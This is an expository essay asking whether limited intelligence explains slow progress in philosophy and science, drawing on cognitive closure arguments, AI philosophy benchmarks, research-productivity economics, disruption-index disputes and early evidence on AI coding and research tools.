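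Closure depends more on the kind of mind than on how intelligent it is. One of McGinn's imaginary beings could think a thousand times faster and still never arrive at the idea of atoms. If people are in that position with a philosophical problem, raising everyone's IQ might not help, though a mind of a different design might find the answer obvious.

### The cut-off for metaphysics

Van Inwagen's argument is about how much intelligence metaphysics requires. In his 1993 textbook *Metaphysics*, he supposes for the sake of argument that IQ measures the ability to do metaphysics. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly couldn't solve the problems of metaphysics, and one with an average of 160 would be better placed to solve them than humans are. He asks why the cut-off should be 90 or 95, just low enough for us, rather than 130, 170 or 250. Chalmers reports a later version, which in outline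 goes like this:

1. Some level of intelligence is enough to answer the big questions.
2. People are well above that level, just at it, or below it.
3. If they were well above it, they would have made more progress.
4. It would be a coincidence if they were just at it.
5. So they are probably below it.

The fourth step depends on how wide a range counts as "just at" the cut-off. Suppose slow progress rules out any IQ cut-off below 90, and all values from 90 to 250 are equally likely. The chance that the cut-off lies between 90 and 100 is then 10 in 160, or about 6 percent. But a species can solve a problem even if its average member can't. If the cut-off applies to individuals, and the most intelligent people reach 160, the chance that somebody can solve the problem is 70 in 160, or about 44 percent. Progress would also be slow if only a handful of people in each generation reached the cut-off.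 These figures only illustrate the argument, since an IQ of 250 has no clear meaning.

Chalmers also replies, more generally, that people seem to be only just intelligent enough to answer a vast range of questions in mathematics and science. They needed thousands of years of written history to arrive at calculus, and most people find it difficult even with a teacher. So people may have crossed a threshold of intelligence beyond which they can answer a wide variety of questions, given time, and these could include philosophical ones.

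There is also reason to expect a species to be near such a threshold, because creatures who have only recently become able to ask hard questions will be barely able to answer them. Nick Bostrom similarly argued that people built a technological civilisation soon after becoming capable of it. This reasoning greatly weakens van Inwagen's appeal to coincidence, but it doesn't show that humans can answer philosophy's questions. Chalmers thinks there is no strong reason to favor either the view that they can or the view that they can't.

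### The same weakness, seen from above

Bostrom speculated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that progress on philosophy's eternal problems has been slow because the human brain is unsuited to the work. On this view, the most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. A mind with even moderate talent for philosophy might then quickly surpass everything people have achieved.

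Bostrom's diagnosis is close to McGinn's and van Inwagen's. If human minds are the obstacle, the returns to intelligence may be low across the human range and then rise steeply somewhere above it. Evidence of a human limit is therefore a reason to expect large gains from better minds. The other explanations give more reason for pessimism about intelligence in general. If there are no facts to find, or thinkers never get evidence that an answer is wrong, the returns will be low for every mind.

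Chalmers is inclined to think that philosophical questions have answers that reason can reach. He has argued that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature and reasoned perfectly could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. He suspects that many of the hardest questions are hard because human reasoning is far from perfect. If so, better reasoning would eventually lead to answers, but any machine that people could build may still fall far short of perfect reasoning.

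### What AI has shown so far

AI offers a way to test these ideas. By late 2026 it had solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, but it had not settled any major question in philosophy to philosophers' satisfaction. The contrast is suggestive, but AI labs have put far more effort into mathematics and coding because a program can automatically reward correct answers in those fields.

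Measurements of AI's progress in philosophy are also scarce. In early 2026, Himmelreich and Meyer noted in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* that within a year AI had gone from completing software tasks that take an expert 56 minutes to completing ones that take about 6.5 hours. Nobody knew how much it had improved at philosophers' tasks.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few measured results. It contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the mind, along with human experts' ratings of how good each critique is. The idea is that philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an objection to it works. One position is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that a woman called Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie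 has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and that everything she believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie has this duty.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique, which scored between 0.95 and 1, is that calling all her beliefs true already endorses her moral beliefs. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. This was one of its largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a typical kind of error, because the model reached a conclusion with little reasoning.

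They then had models rank pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's loss was zero if its ranking matched the main human rater's, and otherwise it was the difference between the two human scores. The average loss was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.158 for GPT-3.5, and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model they tested. Models that were better in general were usually better at ranking critiques too.

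Extra reasoning before the answer hardly helped. In ten comparisons between a model that used it and a similar one that didn't, the score was higher with the extra reasoning six times, lower three times and the same once. No difference was larger than 0.015, which is within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over.

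The test may overstate the models' ability, because most critiques written by AI were weak and the long ones by the researchers were nearly always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the style. A perfect score also means complete agreement with one human expert, so a model with better judgement than hers would lose points wherever it disagreed with her. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how newer ones would do.

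*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. The essay puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. It argues that humans acquired some philosophical insight even though evolution never selected for it, so machines deliberately trained for it should be able to acquire more.

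One of its proposals relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade AI systems until the systems surpassed them, and those systems would then grade the next generation. The proposal's weakness is that good reasoning may not lead to a single answer. As Bentham's Bulldog concedes, an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. The process would then produce increasingly skilful defences of both views, as human philosophy already has.

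According to the essay, a more promising proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs. One might put great weight on intuition and another on simplicity. The developers would test the systems on forecasting, mathematics and science questions with checkable answers, then ask the most accurate systems about ethics and metaphysics.

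This plan relies on good habits of thought carrying over from one subject to the other. Cooper and colleagues' results are mixed on this, because generally stronger models judged arguments better but extra reasoning made little difference. Two systems could also agree on every checkable question, and so get the same score on the test, yet disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals. Human experience is not encouraging either, since L. E. J. Brouwer and David Hilbert, both among the greatest mathematicians of their time, fought bitterly over whether every mathematical statement is either true or false.

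Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to become capable of philosophy more or less by default. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that it will be harder to make them do it in a way that people would endorse on reflection. Much of philosophy extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as when we ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, only ways that people happen to find right.

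Carlsmith also explains why the lack of feedback is worse in philosophy than in other speculative subjects. Someone who forecasts the distant future can at least practice on events a month away. A moral philosopher can see which views become popular, but popularity doesn't show that they are correct. If ethics lacks this kind of feedback, more intelligence may lead to sharper arguments without bringing anyone closer to an answer.

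### Agreement among machines

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if very different AI systems reached the same philosophical conclusions, that would be evidence they had found the truth. Existing models already agree on a lot. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an informal test of five older models. All five accepted that free will is compatible with determinism, as did 59 percent of philosophers in 2009. All five also favored empiricism, the view that knowledge comes mainly from experience, though only 35 percent of philosophers did. They disagreed about whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere.

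*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models agreed on around half of the positions in a broader survey, including that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. Their agreement is very weak evidence about consciousness, because the models probably picked up this answer from similar texts and similar training rather than reaching it independently.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* may soon give a better idea of how well AI can write philosophy. It invited essays written mainly by AI, due by October 31, 2026, and a committee of philosophers that includes Chalmers will judge them. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can produce arguments that experts admire. It wouldn't show that the big questions are any closer to an answer, because philosophers have admired one another's arguments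 for centuries without agreeing.

Philosophers might not read even a decisive argument if a machine wrote it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers use a journal's standards, or a respected colleague's name, as evidence that an argument deserves their time. They have less reason to read text that a machine generated and a person merely approved. If philosophers ignore such work, they could stay divided after a machine had found the answer, and an observer who counted only human opinions would miss the progress.

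A more informative experiment would start with AI models that disagree about physicalism. A laboratory could train several families of models, some on texts that favor physicalism and others on texts that oppose it. Each family would include models of increasing ability, and all of them would debate the question and record their confidence. If the weaker models stayed divided but the most capable ones agreed, whatever view they had started with, limited intelligence would be the most likely reason people have not agreed. If greater ability only made each family better at defending its original view, the more likely problem would be that each side can deny the other's premises, and that there is either no fact or no feedback to settle which premises are right. If the most capable models all settled at 60 percent confidence in physicalism and stayed there, that would suggest they had used the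 available evidence as well as anyone could, and that more evidence would be needed.

The laboratory could first test the method on a question that has already been answered. In 1781 Immanuel Kant argued that people can know without observation that space obeys Euclid's geometry, but Einstein's theory of gravity later implied that space departs slightly from it. If capable models trained on nothing written after Kant failed to identify his argument as doubtful, the laboratory could conclude little from their failure to agree about the mind.

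People's reactions to a machine's answers would help to distinguish a mystery from a hard problem. If a machine produced an argument about consciousness that lifelong opponents on both sides accepted, people would have been able to recognise the answer but not find it. McGinn's hypothesis would gain support if the most capable machines agreed with one another and made predictions about conscious experience that people then confirmed, but still couldn't get anyone to understand why the predictions were right.

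## Why does each new discovery take more researchers?

Transistors are the tiny switches that do the computing on a computer chip, and the number on each chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

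If each researcher achieves less and less, human intelligence might be reaching a limit. The cause could also be that the remaining problems are harder, that researchers have more to learn first, or that journals and employers reward the wrong work. More intelligence would help with some of these obstacles but not others.

### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as

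research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Between 1971 and 2014, the growth rate for chips stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its former level, dropping by about 7 percent a year, or by half every ten years.

Other fields show the same pattern. Yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop, according to the magazine Asterisk. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted newly approved drugs and found that research productivity fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. Across the whole American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has been flat or falling.

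Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the typical pay of a man with at least a bachelor's degree. A laboratory that buys a machine for ten times that pay therefore counts as having hired ten researchers, so some of the measured increase in researchers is spending on equipment.

The estimated decline also depends on which companies are included. According to the blog Nintil, Intel's spending dominates some versions of the chip calculation and makes the decline much steeper. Perhaps some firms became worse at research while ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figure is near the middle of the estimates they tried.

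Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, that constant percentage growth need not be the standard. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling at the end added about two million times as many transistors as one at the beginning. Measured in transistors added per researcher, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold. Percentages are the natural unit for judging whether incomes will keep growing by 2 percent a year, but they are a poorer measure of how well the researchers were thinking.

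In chip research, an 18-fold increase in researchers over 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. The number of researchers rose so much mainly because there were so many doublings. The increase per doubling was much larger for the economy as a whole. At 2 percent a year, income per person doubles a little more than twice in 80 years. Research effort grew 23-fold over roughly that time, or about fourfold for each doubling.

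### Harder to find or harder to sell

Asterisk argues that the problem lies in markets rather than laboratories. In its example, plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers stop buying them. Yields would then stagnate, and anyone who measured ideas by yields would wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

The main evidence comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. The paper examined the path from research to growth in two stages. In the first stage, research still produced ideas. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. When a firm increased its research spending by 10 percent, it typically got 2.6 percent more patents in the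 late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s.

The second stage did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the later years. But after accounting for patents, Fort and colleagues found that the remaining growth fell, especially after 2002. Asterisk suggests that regulation or weak competition may be protecting less productive firms, which have taken market share from more productive ones.

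These findings conflict with Bloom and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the two groups measure different things. If ten authors add 100 books a year to a library of 1,000, the library grows by 10 percent a year. If ten authors later add 200 a year to a library of 10,000, each writes twice as much as before, but the library grows by only 2 percent. Fort and colleagues measure something like books per author, while Bloom and colleagues measure growth per author, so both could be right about the same industry.

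Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, because their number depends on what the law allows and what firms choose to protect. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, while firms in information, management and professional services came to hold most of the rest. Some of the overall improvement may come from this move into newer fields, even if older ones became harder. Weak demand can't easily explain the chip figures either, because buyers were eager for improved chips throughout.

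Even if research has become more profitable for firms, society may not gain as much as they do. According to *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing, the return on a firm's research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but new ideas probably also made rivals' technology obsolete faster. Each firm could then earn a high return by overtaking the others while the industry advanced slowly. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

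The best policy depends on which account is right. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, growth needs more and better researchers. If Fort and colleagues are right, a brilliant new workforce would produce more ideas without removing the main constraint on growth.

### The dispute over disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. A disruptive paper displaces the work it builds on, so later researchers cite it and stop citing its sources. The CD index measures this over, typically, the first five years after publication:

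CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 10, B is 2 and R is 8, the index is (10 − 2)/(10 + 2 + 8), or 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

A paper with no recorded references gets a perfect disruption score if it is cited even once, because B and R are both zero when there are no references for later papers to cite. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) report that a bug in the charting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, although these papers still counted in the averages. Without them, the decline in disruption almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers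 that a database listed as having no references and found that 93 had some. They argue that the apparent decline largely reflects better record-keeping.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that much of the critics' analysis used a worse database than their own. The "papers" without references in that database included 456 For Dummies guides and the Captain Underpants children's books. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Park and colleagues' database, which correctly recorded references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also repeated their analysis on the critics' data after removing all papers that lacked references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the shift toward citing older work in those years.

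The decline is probably real, but smaller than it first appeared. The 2023 paper reported that the average index for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010. When Park and colleagues used their critics' statistical adjustment for missing references, they found a decline of 0.082 across all papers, which they note is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize winner's. The adjusted decline is less than a quarter of the fall originally reported for the physical sciences.

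In February 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues published *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies. The large majority found a decline in disruptiveness. Many of the studies use the same index and 20 drew on a single database, so they are not all independent. The most useful ones measure disruption without citations. One analysis of the wording of American patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, and others found declines among car models and recordings of forró, a Brazilian style of music. However, a study of papers from 1995 to 2015 found that the trend was no larger than noise after statistical controls. Wu and colleagues answer that the steepest fall came before that period.

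One result in the inventory closely resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding. Among 41 million papers, the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, even though the scientific workforce grew far larger.

### Easy discoveries first

In 1897 J. J. Thomson discovered the electron with glass tubes on a laboratory bench. Physicists needed a 27-kilometer underground collider to find the Higgs boson in 2012, and the papers announcing the discovery had thousands of authors. Thomson's successors were as able as he was, but he had already made one of the discoveries possible with bench equipment.

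If researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, progress should slow as a field matures and speed up when a new one opens. The exceptions to declining disruption in Wu and colleagues' inventory mostly fit this prediction. Disruption rose in AI research after 2014, in fetal surgery, and among economics papers that used machine learning after 2010. But AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020, so disruption doesn't always rise in a young field.

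The problems of physics are equally hard in every country, so this explanation implies that research should slow everywhere. According to Asterisk, productivity growth began to slow across the advanced economies about fifty years ago, which favors a shared cause over the mistakes of any one government. But that cause could still be institutional, because countries have copied one another's universities, journals and ways of awarding grants. Journals from China, India and South Korea became more disruptive between 2010 and 2019, but they remained far behind Nature and Science, so they may have been catching up.

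If each discovery takes more researchers mainly because the problems are getting harder, greater intelligence would still help, though with diminishing returns. A more intelligent mind would find hard problems easier, which would put more discoveries within reach.

### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), Benjamin Jones, the economist who modelled bottlenecks in research, argues that each generation therefore has more to learn than the last. Researchers can study for longer or learn a smaller part of the field. Either choice makes them less productive individually, and narrow specialists need colleagues to cover the rest.

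Jones used records of individual inventors and found that age at first invention, specialization and team size had all risen over time. Specialization and teamwork were also greater in fields with a deeper stock of knowledge. This comparison helps separate the effect of accumulated knowledge from other changes over time, such as management fashions and easier collaboration between cities, which are less likely to affect deep fields more than shallow ones.

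Nobel Prize winners and great inventors also started later over the twentieth century. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) reports that the average age at which they did their noted work rose by six years, and that they did not make up for the late start with more productive years after early middle age. *Publish or Perish* (2023), an analysis of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' work declines throughout their careers, so the years lost to a late start could be the most valuable ones. The decline is easy to miss because weaker scientists leave, which makes older scientists look better as a group.

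A later start accounts for only a small part of the fall in research productivity. If a scientist's best years run from 25 to 45, starting six years later cuts them from 20 to 14, and a field then needs about 1.4 times as many scientists to do the same work, far less than the 18-fold increase for chips. Narrower expertise could account for much more of the fall. A problem that combines optics, chemistry and statistics may once have needed one well-read person and may now need three specialists, who also have to explain their subjects to one another.

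When a field starts over, there is less to learn. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote the paper that began modern quantum mechanics, and nobody then had decades of experience with the subject.

Greater intelligence should be especially useful against this obstacle if it includes faster learning or a larger memory. Someone who could master three specialties by 25 could work without a team and spend their best years on research. Brilliant reasoning would help much less if the person still learned at the usual speed.

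### Crowded fields

More papers can make it harder for any one of them to get attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors link their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete when many arrive at once, so none has time to spread through the whole field.

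In fields that publish more papers each year, the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations and their ranking changes less from year to year. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 percent received 1.5 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7 percent. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25. In a field with 100,000, it is 0.74.

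Chu and Evans also counted the new papers that ranked among the most disruptive 5 percent. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 8.8 percent of new papers qualified, or about 88. The share was 3.6 percent (about 360 papers) in fields with 10,000 papers a year and 0.6 percent (about 600) in fields with 100,000. Fields with 100 times as many papers had only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones.

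Large fields tend to be old, so their easy discoveries may already have been made. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time. They also found that experienced scientists cited the famous papers more often as their field grew, which suggests that crowding changes behavior and that the pattern isn't just a habit of younger generations. But they acknowledge that their data can't rule out other causes.

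Smarter authors would do little to relieve a shortage of readers' attention, and more authors would make it worse. Smarter readers might help a great deal, because someone who could read all 100,000 papers and judge each on its merits would not need to rely on famous names.

### Grants, regulators and rewards

Scientists often complain that grant committees prefer safe projects, and one study in Wu and colleagues' inventory links falling disruption to reviewers who reject work that departs from the prevailing view. Regulation may be another cause. A new drug must pass years of trials, which have become longer and more expensive.

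Grant committees and regulators may well slow down biology, but they can't be the general cause, because research productivity has also fallen where they have little power. No regulator has to approve a denser chip, and companies pay for much of the research. Yet research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year for chips, faster than for drugs, where the fivefold fall amounts to about 3.5 percent a year.

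Career rewards are a harder explanation to dismiss because every researcher has an employer. Suppose a young scientist has five years to earn a permanent post. A safe project yields one modest paper a year. A risky one has a 10 percent chance each year of a discovery worth twenty such papers, so on average it is worth twice as much. But a scientist who takes the risk every year has a 59 percent chance of ending up with nothing, and a university that counts papers will choose someone else. Career incentives can therefore hold back the field, as in philosophy, where a new objection may earn more credit than agreement. Chu and Evans add that scientists who agreed with them and published less would hurt their own prospects and those of their students.

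Companies also have a reason to be cautious, since a radical product may destroy the sales of an existing one. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 143,000 AI researchers, which found that those who moved from universities to industry went on to produce less disruptive work.

Some evidence that people can hold a field back comes from what happens after a leading scientist dies. In *Does science advance one funeral at a time?*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared areas of the life sciences whose leading figure died unexpectedly early with similar areas whose leader lived. After the death, the star's collaborators published less in the area and outsiders published more. The death didn't make the problems easier or reduce the burden of knowledge, so something else about the star's presence had kept outsiders away. This doesn't establish that the field produced more per scientist afterwards,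 since some of the outsiders would otherwise have made discoveries elsewhere.

Evidence on reforms is thinner because funders rarely assign scientists to different rules at random. In a 2011 study, Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared similar American biologists funded under two systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for long periods and tolerates early failure, while the National Institutes of Health mostly funds specified projects for shorter periods. The Hughes scientists produced more highly cited papers and more flops, as would be expected if they took greater risks. However, the institute chooses people it considers promising, so this selection may explain some of the difference.

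Rules can also make inventions less disruptive. An American law that took effect in 2000 made most patent applications public after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until the patent office granted them. A study that used this change to test for cause and effect found that the share of non-disruptive patents rose substantially, according to Wu and colleagues. If laws and grants can change which ideas people pursue, some of the decline should be reversible without anyone becoming more intelligent. If the rules stay the same, more intelligent scientists might only get better at producing safe papers.

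### Are researchers less able than they were?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, dispute the assumption, shared by all these explanations, that today's researchers are as good as earlier ones. The share of American workers employed in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s, largely because many more people go to college. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers must on average be less able.

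Ekerdt and Wu had no tests of research ability, so they inferred it from earnings. People who left research for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were weaker than average. From comparisons like this, they estimate that average ability among American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. They also cite Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the government added places in 2002.

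This decline is unrelated to any limit on intelligence, and it should stop once the share of people in research stops rising. A standard economic model predicts nearly twice the long-run growth rate when it accounts for the decline.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions. Earnings are a rough guide to scientific ability, as the Swedish finance workers showed. Ekerdt and Wu also assume that the population's abilities stayed constant. If part of the rise in IQ scores was a real gain in reasoning, researchers' average ability fell by less than they estimate. Finally, they assume that research output rises in proportion to ability, so their model can't be evidence that more able people would speed up discovery.

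Even if the estimate is correct, it leaves most of the increase in chip researchers unexplained. Halving average ability would double the number of researchers a field needs, and the shorter careers in the earlier example would multiply that number by 1.4. Together, these effects produce an increase of a little under threefold. Harder problems, narrower expertise, costlier equipment and badly designed rewards would have to account for a further sixfold increase.

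## Where AI has made intelligence plentiful, what has improved?

If a shortage of intelligence was holding back science and industry, results should have improved quickly once AI made thinking plentiful. In 2025 and 2026 AI took over much of the work of writing software, summarising research and analysing data, and researchers have begun to measure the effect on the finished products. This is an imperfect test because AI is much faster and cheaper than people but not always better, so its effects are better evidence about the benefits of more thinking than about the benefits of greater intelligence.

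### Five things that limit the returns

Amodei rejects two extreme predictions about very capable AI. One is that it would transform the world within days. The other is that it would add very little, because data and society already set the pace. He expects the truth to vary from task to task, and he names five factors that can hold intelligence back:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
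- **Need for data.** Where nobody has made the relevant measurements, reasoning can't replace them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** When three bodies orbit one another under gravity, even a very powerful AI could generally predict their paths only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
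- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He still believes the returns to intelligence in biology are high. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Part of his evidence is that some discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, were delayed for years because the scientific community failed to support promising work. But those delays are better evidence of a shortage of support than of a shortage of intelligence, since the inventors already had the idea.

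The effect of a tenfold increase also depends on how the parts of biology fit together. Suppose the major discoveries provide half of all progress. If the other half adds to them, the field would progress 5.5 times as fast with ten times as many discoveries. If the other half consists of steps that every advance must go through, such as testing, the field would progress only 1.8 times as fast.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

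The lower figure comes from a rule named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If thinking takes 60 percent of a project's time, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 2.2 times as fast. Instant thinking would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 percent of the work would take as long as before.

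Once thinking is ten times as fast, it takes up only 13 percent of the project's time. Doubling the speed of thinking from there would raise the total speed-up from 2.2 times to 2.3 times, while halving the time spent on everything else would raise it to 3.8 times. Greater intelligence could save some of that other time too, if choosing better experiments meant that the project needed fewer of them.

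How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the share of the work it speeds up. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a research project in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Doing both 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. An Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude provides rough estimates of the real shares. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), researchers spend 28.6 percent of their working time collecting data and 7.1 percent developing ideas and hypotheses. If AI did everything except collect data, and did it instantly, research would go 3.5 times as fast. Even that may be too optimistic, because it is based on working hours and leaves out waiting time, such as the three days a biologist may wait for cells to grow after spending ten minutes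 feeding them.

The number of projects can grow even if each one takes a minimum amount of time. Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could work on them at the same time. Ten times as many five-year projects would produce ten times as many results, but the first results would still take five years and the laboratories would need funding.

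### From lines of code to finished software

Programmers were among the first workers to adopt AI, and the websites where they store code record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest of these sites, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

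Developers who adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the versions packaged for people to use. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they expected to be busy. However, Demirer and colleagues found no sign that the matched developers had been diverging before adoption, and a busy period wouldn't easily explain why so little of the extra code led to new releases.

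Their explanation is that every stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how well one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At any value below one, increasing only one input can raise output only up to a limit. For example, if the two inputs start out equally important and human effort stays the same, at 0.25 doubling the AI's contribution would raise the stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited contribution would raise it by only 26 percent.

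Demirer and colleagues also examined four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users, and the data don't show whether this is because the apps are poor or because people need time to find them. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI helps most.

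*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such bottleneck inside a company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, as measured by pull requests (proposed code changes). The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

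By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The typical request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, estimated average effects of about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was clearly different from zero. He et al. argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

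The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of requests that a person reviewed then fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. AI may therefore have relieved the bottleneck it had created. Or the company may have accepted less scrutiny and not yet seen the harm, since code can work for years before anyone discovers that it is hard to maintain.

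### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

Scientists may face a similar backlog. Many already struggle to get enough time at experimental facilities, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Google DeepMind expects the shortage to get worse because AI agents make hypotheses easier to produce but don't speed up testing to the same extent. Automated laboratories could help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields.

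A growing backlog of untested hypotheses could mean that experiments have become the scarce input. It could also mean that AI is producing many poor ideas, since adding a hypothesis to a list takes almost no effort.

Scientists say AI saves them time, but their estimates should be treated with some caution. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that included a survey of 251 scientists. They estimated that ChatGPT almost doubled the speed of their research tasks, but about 45 percent said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. Participants had volunteered for a free research version of ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

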